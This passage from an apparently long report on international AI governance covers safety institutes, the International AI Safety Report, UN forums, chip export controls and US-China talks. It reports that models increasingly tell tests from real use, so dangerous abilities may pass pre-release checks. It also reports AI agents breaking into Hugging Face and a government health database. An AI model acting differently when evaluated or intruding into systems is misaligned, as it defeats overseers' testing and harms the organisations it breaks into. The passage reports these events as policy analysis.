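The finding about method matters for interoperability. If two institutes get different scores because one lets a model try a task ten times and the other only once, neither government can safely accept the other's result. Working out a common procedure is slow, but governments would need one before they could carry out the plan they agreed at Bletchley Park for sharing results.

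Politicians also changed the institutes' purpose. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for national security risks, but it also assesses foreign competitors' systems and is supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The institutes' network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

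The new names reflect a change in politics, but the tests have changed much less. Biological weapons and cyberattacks, which were on Sunak's agenda in 2023, are still central to the work. The harms Harris described in London have lost priority, since neither institute now treats bias as a main concern.

In Britain and the United States, access to unreleased models still depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. The EU has gone furthest among the participants in the 2023 testing plan, because its AI Office can now demand access to a model on the European market.

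### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley Park also agreed to support an "independent and inclusive" report on the science of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Britain paid for the report and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing. Participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel, but the researchers would decide the report's contents. China also supported it, making it one of the few documents on AI risk that both American and Chinese experts have worked on.

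Bengio's team published an interim version for Seoul in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Because AI was changing too fast for an annual report, the team added two short updates that autumn. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel.

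The 2026 edition covers misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects such as those on jobs. It does not recommend policies. Three of its findings matter most for the testing that governments began in 2023:

- Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.
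- Results in tests often failed to predict how useful or harmful a model would be in practice.

The second finding weakens the case for testing before release. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the institute and the developer can both follow the procedure correctly and still be wrong about the model. Testers can make their tests more realistic or study the model's internal workings, but neither method is reliable yet.

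The report resembles the UN's climate science assessments, except that governments do not approve its summary line by line. This makes it quicker to write and harder to weaken, but also gives governments less reason to feel bound by it. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel with a wider membership.

### Did the summits lose their purpose?

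Critics can point out that the stronger policies participants put off in 2023 did not become agreements in Seoul, Paris or New Delhi, and that governments missed their own target for shared risk thresholds. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Menon had warned at the end of the first summit that it could become "a triumph of style over substance" if Britain got the next steps wrong, and he was largely right about the declarations.

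The more favourable view rests on the work that continues between summits. In 2023, the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* gave credit for the testing agreement and the permanent institute, neither of which had been certain beforehand. Three years later, the institutes still test models, their network still meets, and Bengio's team has published two full reports. Officials in several countries can now examine a frontier model themselves, which hardly any could do at the start of 2023.

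The summits were only partly responsible for this. Britain's taskforce existed before Bletchley Park, the United States had been planning its institute for months, and Anthropic and OpenAI had begun publishing safety frameworks before Seoul. The scientific report is the clearest example of something a summit created. Otherwise, the meetings probably helped most by setting deadlines. A company that had promised a framework before Paris, or a government that wanted an announcement for Seoul, had a reason to finish the work by then.

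Outside the summits, some governments have given voluntary commitments a legal basis, as participants at Bletchley Park had suggested. The EU and California now require safety frameworks much like those that companies promised in Seoul. Neither law applies to a developer that stays out of the market it covers, so the international problem that Sunak raised in 2023 remains.

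## The United Nations and the countries left out of smaller forums

The 28 countries at Bletchley Park made up about a seventh of the United Nations' membership. The other 165 had no say in the declaration, although many of their citizens were already using the models it covered. Every state has a seat at the UN, and governments outside the smaller forums wanted more of the work on AI done there. But the UN's 193 members take longer to reach agreement than a smaller group does, and they usually agree on less.

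### Why size makes agreement harder

Suppose every member must consent to a draft, and each country has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of blocking it. A group of seven would then adopt the draft 87% of the time, a group of 28 would adopt it 57% of the time, and a group of 193 only 2% of the time. Real governments do better because they negotiate in blocs and don't object at random. Drafters also remove whatever might provoke an objection, so universal texts tend to pass but also tend to be vague.

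The UN's two main political bodies can include or reach countries left out of smaller forums in different ways. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto, but resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations. The Security Council has 15 members and can bind every state. A binding decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

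In 2004 the Council used this power to require every country to pass laws against terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. In theory it could likewise require every country to regulate its frontier AI developers, which would extend national rules very directly. But nearly all of those developers are in the United States and China, and either country could veto the requirement.

### The 118 countries in none of the initiatives

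Seven countries agreed on the G7 code in 2023. The Global Partnership on AI had 28 member countries plus the EU, and at least 56 countries took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty. Many of these were the same countries.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined which countries had joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD's and G20's AI principles of 2019, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe's drafting group, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

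| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

Participation was concentrated even among the 75 countries that had joined at least one initiative. The advisory body's figures add up to 211 places across the seven initiatives, and the 21 countries that had each joined at least four held 114 of them.

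The choice of initiatives exaggerates the gap somewhat. The G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe all restrict membership, so a sample that includes them was bound to show many countries missing. The count also gives Tuvalu and Indonesia equal weight. According to draft slides on the advisory body's work, published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, only nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations. The small forums were therefore missing very little for the purpose of covering the companies that build frontier models, but they left out most of the world's governments, which matters if the aim is to give a say to the people those models affect.

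### The Security Council meeting of July 2023

Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023 and convened the Council's first debate on AI on the 18th. The debate produced no outcome, as Security Council Report had expected in its *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023). It is useful mainly as a record of what the big powers wanted before any of that year's agreements existed. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* summarises each speech.

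- **Britain:** James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said the world urgently needed to shape the governance of AI, and announced the summit that his government would hold that autumn.
- **United States:** Jeffrey DeLaurentis pointed to President Biden's talks with AI companies and asked other countries to endorse an American declaration on military AI. He offered to work with other member states but did not ask for a UN body. He also warned against using AI to censor or repress people, as Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reported.
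- **China:** Zhang Jun supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting guiding principles. He wanted developing countries to have equal access to AI, and told leading companies to avoid risky technology that could do serious harm.
- **Russia:** Dmitry Polyanskiy objected that the General Assembly was already discussing autonomous weapons and that the Council would duplicate its work. According to Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, Russia thought that specialists should discuss AI before the Council took it up.

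China's support for the UN was partly self-interested. It had no seat in the G7 or the OECD, but it could expect many developing countries to vote with it in the General Assembly. The United States had the opposite incentive because it could get most of what it wanted from a few allies and a handful of American companies.

Several smaller countries asked for more than the big powers did. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister called for an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor the use of AI, and Gabon wanted a regulatory framework with control mechanisms. The United Arab Emirates wanted common rules "before it is too late" but warned against making them too rigid.

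António Guterres, the Secretary-General, welcomed proposals for a new UN body to support governments' work on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that there were no agreed standards for testing models for misuse or safety, and that governments had to develop the ability to test them instead of leaving it to companies.

### The advisory body and the agency it did not recommend

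On 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed his executive order, Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months. According to the United Nations, the body's 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers, and included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

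The members published interim findings that December. They proposed five principles, such as governing AI in the public interest and basing its governance on the UN Charter and human rights law. They also listed seven functions that somebody would have to perform, roughly from easiest to hardest, and left for later the decision about which institutions to build. The list began with regular scientific assessments of AI and ended with binding, enforceable norms.

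By the time of their final report in September 2024, they had settled on the easier end of that list. They made seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel | The General Assembly set one up in August 2025 |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue once a year, starting in July 2026 |
| An exchange for AI standards | Governments encouraged standards bodies to cooperate |
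| A network for training and expertise | Governments promised partnerships but no new institution |
| A global fund for AI | Guterres sought $3 billion in voluntary contributions |
| A global framework for AI data | A UN working group on data governance |
| An AI office in the UN secretariat | An office for digital technologies in general, from January 2025 |

The standards exchange was a response to the rapid growth in AI standards, which had no agreed definitions of words like "fairness" and "safety". The advisory body counted three AI standards published by the main international standards organisations by 2018 and 117 by June 2024.

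The members considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one "at this time". They thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They also left formal red lines and a joint research body like CERN as possibilities for later.

Part of the reason was that the members had heard some people predict boundless benefits and others warn of extinction, and could not say who was right. They also preferred a "light, agile structure" that could coordinate existing work and change with the technology. Politics must have played a part too. The final text was a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full. It is hard to see 39 people from companies, universities and governments agreeing on the powers of an inspectorate, or the United States and China accepting one if they had.

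### From two resolutions to a panel

The General Assembly had meanwhile begun passing resolutions on AI. In 2024, the United States and China each led one and co-sponsored the other's.

| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote; more than 120 co-sponsors |
| 1 July 2024 | China-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | No vote; more than 140 co-sponsors |
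| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote on the text, after members refused by 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, to consider a Russian amendment to the wider pact |
| 26 August 2025 | Terms for the scientific panel and the yearly dialogue | No vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |

The American resolution encouraged governments to regulate AI at home and asked everyone not to use systems that could not comply with human rights law. It also called for help for developing countries, which partly explains its long list of co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution was mostly about that help, but it also asked for an open and "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI, wording that China could quote against American controls on chip exports. Neither resolution covered military AI or created a duty for any developer.

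Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of promises on digital technology, three days after the advisory body published its final report. In the compact, they agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue, and asked Guterres for ideas on voluntary funding to build AI capacity in poorer countries. They took another 11 months to agree on how the panel and dialogue would work.

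Under the terms set in August 2025, the panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments which law to pass. The panel covers a broader subject than the International AI Safety Report, and governments vote to appoint its members, but Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both.

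The dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year to discuss topics such as safety, human rights, capacity and how to make national rules interoperable. One developed and one developing country co-chair it. Guterres launched it in New York in September 2025 (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

### American objections and the first dialogue

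By then the American position had changed. On 24 September 2025, the day before the launch, the Security Council held another debate on AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported that members disagreed on whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

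The United States went further in February 2026, when it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's members. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The US also complained that the selection had not been transparent.

The complaint about dictating does not fit the panel well, since its members are not allowed to recommend policies. The complaint about selection is stronger, because Guterres chose 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates and governments voted on the list as a whole. The administration may also have considered that if the panel's scientists reported every year that frontier models were becoming more dangerous, governments that wanted a regulator could cite an official finding.

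American opposition could also affect funding. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, which the UN was already cutting sharply in 2026. The fund for poorer countries depends entirely on voluntary contributions.

The first full dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the annual "AI for Good" summit of the UN's telecommunications agency. Under its terms, the chairs summarise the discussion, so participants did not have to negotiate any commitments. The dialogue came at a bad time, amid the split described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and China was promoting its own international AI organisation that same month.

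### The Security Council returns to frontier AI

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). One reason was that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face that July. The UN's scientific panel published an account of the break-in just as the Assembly opened.

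On 23 September, France chaired the first Security Council meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Bengio and three company heads briefed the Council. Their proposals, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported in some detail, had a good deal in common:

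- **Yoshua Bengio** asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments about new vulnerabilities. He said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.
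- **Dario Amodei** of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.
- **Clément Delangue** of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their agents had done. He was more worried about a few companies or countries having powerful AI than about powerful AI as such.

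Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these to agree on, because governments can report an accident without letting inspectors into a data centre. An agreement would still need the details that the G7 left out of its code, such as a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it. A 1972 treaty already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any means, so Amodei's proposed ban would add something only if it made governments stop their companies' models from helping private individuals develop them. Much of the technology needed for his verification proposal does not exist yet.

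If companies judge their own evidence, Altman's rule is close to the safety frameworks that OpenAI and others had already promised in Seoul.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write rules together within the UN and set up a global system for governing AI. Kratsios replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and said AI should be a shared asset for humanity, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

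Russia did not fully agree with either superpower. Its delegate said that people had to keep control of AI but that each state should choose its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). He accepted international dialogue if it was inclusive, based on consensus and limited to governments. Britain's foreign secretary wanted safe models, openness from companies and better preparation for accidents.

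Three years after the first meeting, the speakers were much more specific about the danger. Their governments' positions on the UN had moved further apart, mainly because the United States had gone from cautious cooperation to refusal.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Two days before the Council met, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal. Støre had explained his reasons the previous week in an interview published in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

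The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders who signed it want:

1. companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks
2. governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation
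3. UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a threshold of capability.

In the third request, the leaders return to the kind of institution that the advisory body had put off two years earlier, but they ask governments only to "explore" it and do not mention enforcement. They address the first request to companies, but a test is mandatory only if a law requires it, so most of the leaders would first have to pass such a law at home.

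The call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, and the text is still open to others. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the launch list, which also included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, making it more varied than most small groups.

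None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed at the launch, although France was about to ask the Council for global rules. Without the United States and China, the signatories had very few frontier developers. They can still pass laws for models sold in their own markets, and the Commission already enforces one, but they cannot give an international institution access to the laboratories it would need to inspect.

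The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause in 2023, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

### Access to computing, data and skills

For many developing countries, the more immediate problem is that they have little AI to regulate. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Few models work well in smaller African or Asian languages because there is little text to train them on, and graduates who can build such models often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Governments in this position have asked for help with computing power, data and training as part of any agreement on safety.

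This is partly a question of fairness, because if an agreement only restricts what people may build, countries that have already built it keep their lead. The second request in the Norwegian and Finnish call also reflects a practical argument. A regulator without computers or trained staff cannot test a model, so it has to trust the developer or the developer's government. Providing computers and training helps safety rules work in more places.

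In return for payment, countries without an AI industry can refuse to host developers who are avoiding strict rules. Those developers need somewhere to put their chips, and a country that has received nothing from an agreement has little reason to turn the investment away. Rich countries therefore have a self-interested reason to pay.

But the sums under discussion are small. If donors provided all $3 billion that Guterres wants and the UN divided it equally among the 118 countries that belong to none of the seven initiatives, each would get about $25 million. At around $30,000 for an advanced chip, that would buy about 850 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. A university could do useful work with them, for example on models for local languages. But training a model the size of GPT-4 on them would take about two years at 40% utilization, and the model would be far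 out of date by the time it was finished.

By the same calculation, sharing computing power through a fund of this size should not spread dangerous abilities. Sharing the most capable models would be riskier. China and Delangue both argued at the Council for more open-source AI, which gives poorer countries good models at almost no cost, but nobody can recall an open model's weights if it turns out to be dangerous.

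Liberia's ambassador told the Council in September 2026 that it could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence, and that regulating too much or too little would be a mistake.

### Are universal forums too slow?

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams and cannot keep up with AI. The record since 2023 mostly supports this. The G7 published a code five months after launching the Hiroshima Process, and the Bletchley Declaration came about five months after Sunak sought Biden's backing. The UN held its first dialogue in Geneva almost 33 months after appointing its advisory body, and the dialogue gives governments only a chance to talk.

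The UN has acted faster when it did not need to negotiate. Members took 17 months to appoint its panel after promising one, but the panel published an account of the July break-in within about two months. An institution is slow to create but can act fairly fast once it exists, which is an argument for setting one up before it is needed.

A body of 193 members could not handle some frontier risks in time. If a stolen model is spreading or an agent is attacking hospitals, a few technical agencies have to respond within hours. The dozen or so institutes with the staff to work out how to test a new model can also do so more easily among themselves. Six governments and ten companies acted as a small group outside the UN when they signed the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

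But the small forums have not produced a verified limit on frontier AI either. An institution with the powers that Støre and Stubb describe would need the consent of Washington and Beijing whether it had two members or 193. Including every country adds years to negotiations over a panel's terms or a fund's rules, but much less time to the hardest negotiation, which would be mainly between those two governments. The UN's next dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

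## Rivalry and talks between the United States and China

Any serious limit on frontier AI would need the consent of both the United States and China. In 2023 both governments said they wanted to talk about AI safety. But while the United States was discussing shared dangers with Chinese diplomats, it was also restricting Chinese companies' access to the advanced chips they needed, and it tightened those restrictions two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit.

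### What the chip controls covered

Export controls are national rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. On 7 October 2022, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that later proposed the reporting rule, began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China and said it would normally refuse applications. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips.

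BIS required a licence for advanced AI chips, which it defined as those with a processing score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Transfer speed matters because thousands of chips have to work together to train a large model. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

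Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 with slower links. It later modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way and sold it to China as the H800. Both modified chips were legal, and the H800 had more than three times the processing score of the A100, which BIS had set out to keep from China.

On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped its link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger the licence requirement. It also began counting a chip's processing power per square millimetre, because buyers could otherwise get round the limit by joining many small chips. BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

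Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. The new rule's lighter requirements began at 2,400 for a chip of that density.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Score per square millimetre | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | Licence needed under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
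| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The controls did not stop Chinese companies from keeping the chips they already had or renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

Washington also needed help restricting chip-making machines, since the Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies make some of the most important types. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict them in January 2023, without publishing the terms, and had their own rules in force by September. This was probably the most effective use of diplomacy that year to extend an American AI rule. The United States persuaded two allies to change their binding rules on hardware within eight months, while on safety it was asking for voluntary promises.

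### How each side explained the controls

American officials justified the export controls by saying that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, and to run surveillance systems that violated human rights. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the 2023 update to the controls, she said the aim was still to limit China's access to chips that could produce breakthroughs with military uses, and that the United States did not want to hurt China's economy.

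Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks before the first controls. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of using national security as a pretext for the controls, and in December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization. The United States answered that the organization should not judge questions of national security. Xi Jinping told Biden in November 2023 that holding back China's technology was an attempt to contain its development.

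The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. A company can use the same chip to train a model for an army or for a translation app, so even a control with a purely military motive slows the whole industry. Chinese officials had little reason to care about the motive if the effect was the same, and Sullivan's speech gave them grounds to doubt that the motive was purely military.

### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

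Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after BIS tightened the chip controls. He was speaking in Beijing at a forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme, to an audience mostly from developing countries. The forum had been scheduled months earlier, so the initiative can't have been written overnight in response to the tighter controls, but its wording on supply chains was plainly about the chip controls.

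The initiative is a short list of non-binding principles. The table compares them with what the United States was doing at the time.

| Question | China's initiative | US approach in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How should governments deal with risk? | Test and assess AI according to its level of risk, and keep it under human control | Collect test results for the largest models and encourage voluntary promises |
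| Who should write international rules? | Discussions within the UN, perhaps leading to a new institution, with more say for developing countries | The G7 and other chosen partners, with no new UN regulator |
| Who may develop AI? | Every country equally, whatever its size or political system | Support for developing countries, but licences for the best chips |
| May a country restrict supplies? | No barriers or "unilateral coercive measures" | Yes, to protect national security |
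| Whose values apply? | Each country's own laws and sovereignty | Human rights and democratic values |

The two governments' positions overlap in the first row. Both thought developers should test dangerous systems, and two weeks later both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which has similar language. Chinese and American officials could have discussed how to test a model for help with biological weapons without settling the issues in any of the other rows.

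The rest of the initiative was much harder for Washington to accept, because endorsing it would have meant agreeing that American export controls were illegitimate. The initiative's emphasis on sovereignty also suited the Chinese government, since it left foreign bodies no grounds to object to China's requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values". China took the same themes to the UN General Assembly in 2024.

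### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through talks between the two governments. They also agreed to resume military contacts, which China had cut off the year before. Neither side changed its position on chips, and Biden told Xi that the United States would keep preventing American technology from being used against it.

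The talks took six months to arrange. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists the delegations that met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

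The two governments issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, calls the outcomes of the dialogue modest.

Part of the trouble was that the two sides wanted different things from the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an analysis of both rounds of talks, suggests a reason. China seemed to treat AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which cooperation could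 stabilise the whole relationship, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is right, the Chinese side could consider the meeting a success because it took place, while an American specialist who had come to compare test methods would have gained very little.

The two governments did not hold a second round of talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel and Center's position at the State Department both ended with the change of president in January 2025. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Tsinghua University scholar finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on AI.

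### Military AI and the nuclear statement

Section 11 of Biden's executive order limited his diplomats' main task to matters outside military and intelligence areas. Military AI already had its own forums. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held a conference in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its nonbinding call to action on using military AI responsibly and in keeping with international law.

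On the last day of the conference, the United States published a declaration of its own with more specific content. States that endorse the political declaration on military AI say they will, among other things:

- review the legality of AI weapons and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses
- train the people who use the systems, so that they understand the limits and don't simply trust the output
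- test systems for well-defined uses throughout their service
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The declaration is non-binding and has no means of verification. Nearly 60 countries had joined by the end of 2024, about twice as many as when Kamala Harris promoted it in London. Most were American allies and partners, and China and Russia did not join.

In papers for UN arms control talks, China had asked states, above all the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways their makers did not expect. Few weapons that anyone wants to build have all of these features, so such a ban would leave China and everyone else free to develop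 most autonomous weapons. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The February 2023 text of the American declaration asked states to keep people in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The final version, from November 2023, left this out. At a second conference on military AI, held in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a plan that restored the nuclear wording, but China did not.

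On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The Asia Society paper calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The Lima statement is narrower than the text China had declined in Seoul, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a person would still give any order to launch, but the false report might in effect have determined the decision.

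Outsiders cannot verify the statement either, since no inspector will see how Chinese or American nuclear command works. The lack of verification matters less here than it would for frontier models. In the two-country example, each side gained by breaking its promise, but neither government has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, even if the other does. Each would probably keep this promise without an agreement. The statement was still useful as reassurance, and it showed that the two countries could agree on a sentence about AI while chip controls were in force.

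The habit did not spread to the wider conferences. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

### China founds its own organisation

China's 2023 initiative had put the UN at the centre of AI governance. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a ceremony in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. António Guterres attended. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, guided by the UN Charter, that will promote cooperation and safe and equitable development.

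China's foreign ministry says the organisation responds to the wishes of developing countries and would help narrow the gap in access to AI. Votes and speeches at the UN show that these countries do want this, and China can offer open models and engineering help that many governments would welcome. The organisation's stated aims have little to do with restraining the companies that build frontier models. It also gives China a group in which it is the leading AI power and the other members come to it, as the G7 does for the United States.

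### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University write that people in China watched closely for any sign of movement on chip export controls. They report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not on the first list of business leaders for the trip but boarded the president's plane when it stopped for fuel in Alaska.

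Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks for the American side. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes consultant Paul Triolo, who expected that a first meeting would not solve any major problems but might settle basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. The two teams met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Hürriyet Daily News's *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warnings.

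On 24 September, the second day of the visit, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he expected no new guardrails. "I want to leave it exactly where it is", he said, adding that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). A day later the White House announced two agreements, one to hold a regular dialogue between the governments on the risks and benefits of AI and the other to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

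This channel could be valuable. *China US launch AI dialogue*, a survey of Chinese experts by the newsletter AI Safety in China, includes a Tsinghua scholar's warning that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The break-in at Hugging Face that July made this plausible. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing would want to know within hours whether Washington had sent them. The scholar thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as comparing test methods or rehearsing for a crisis, where both sides clearly share a risk.

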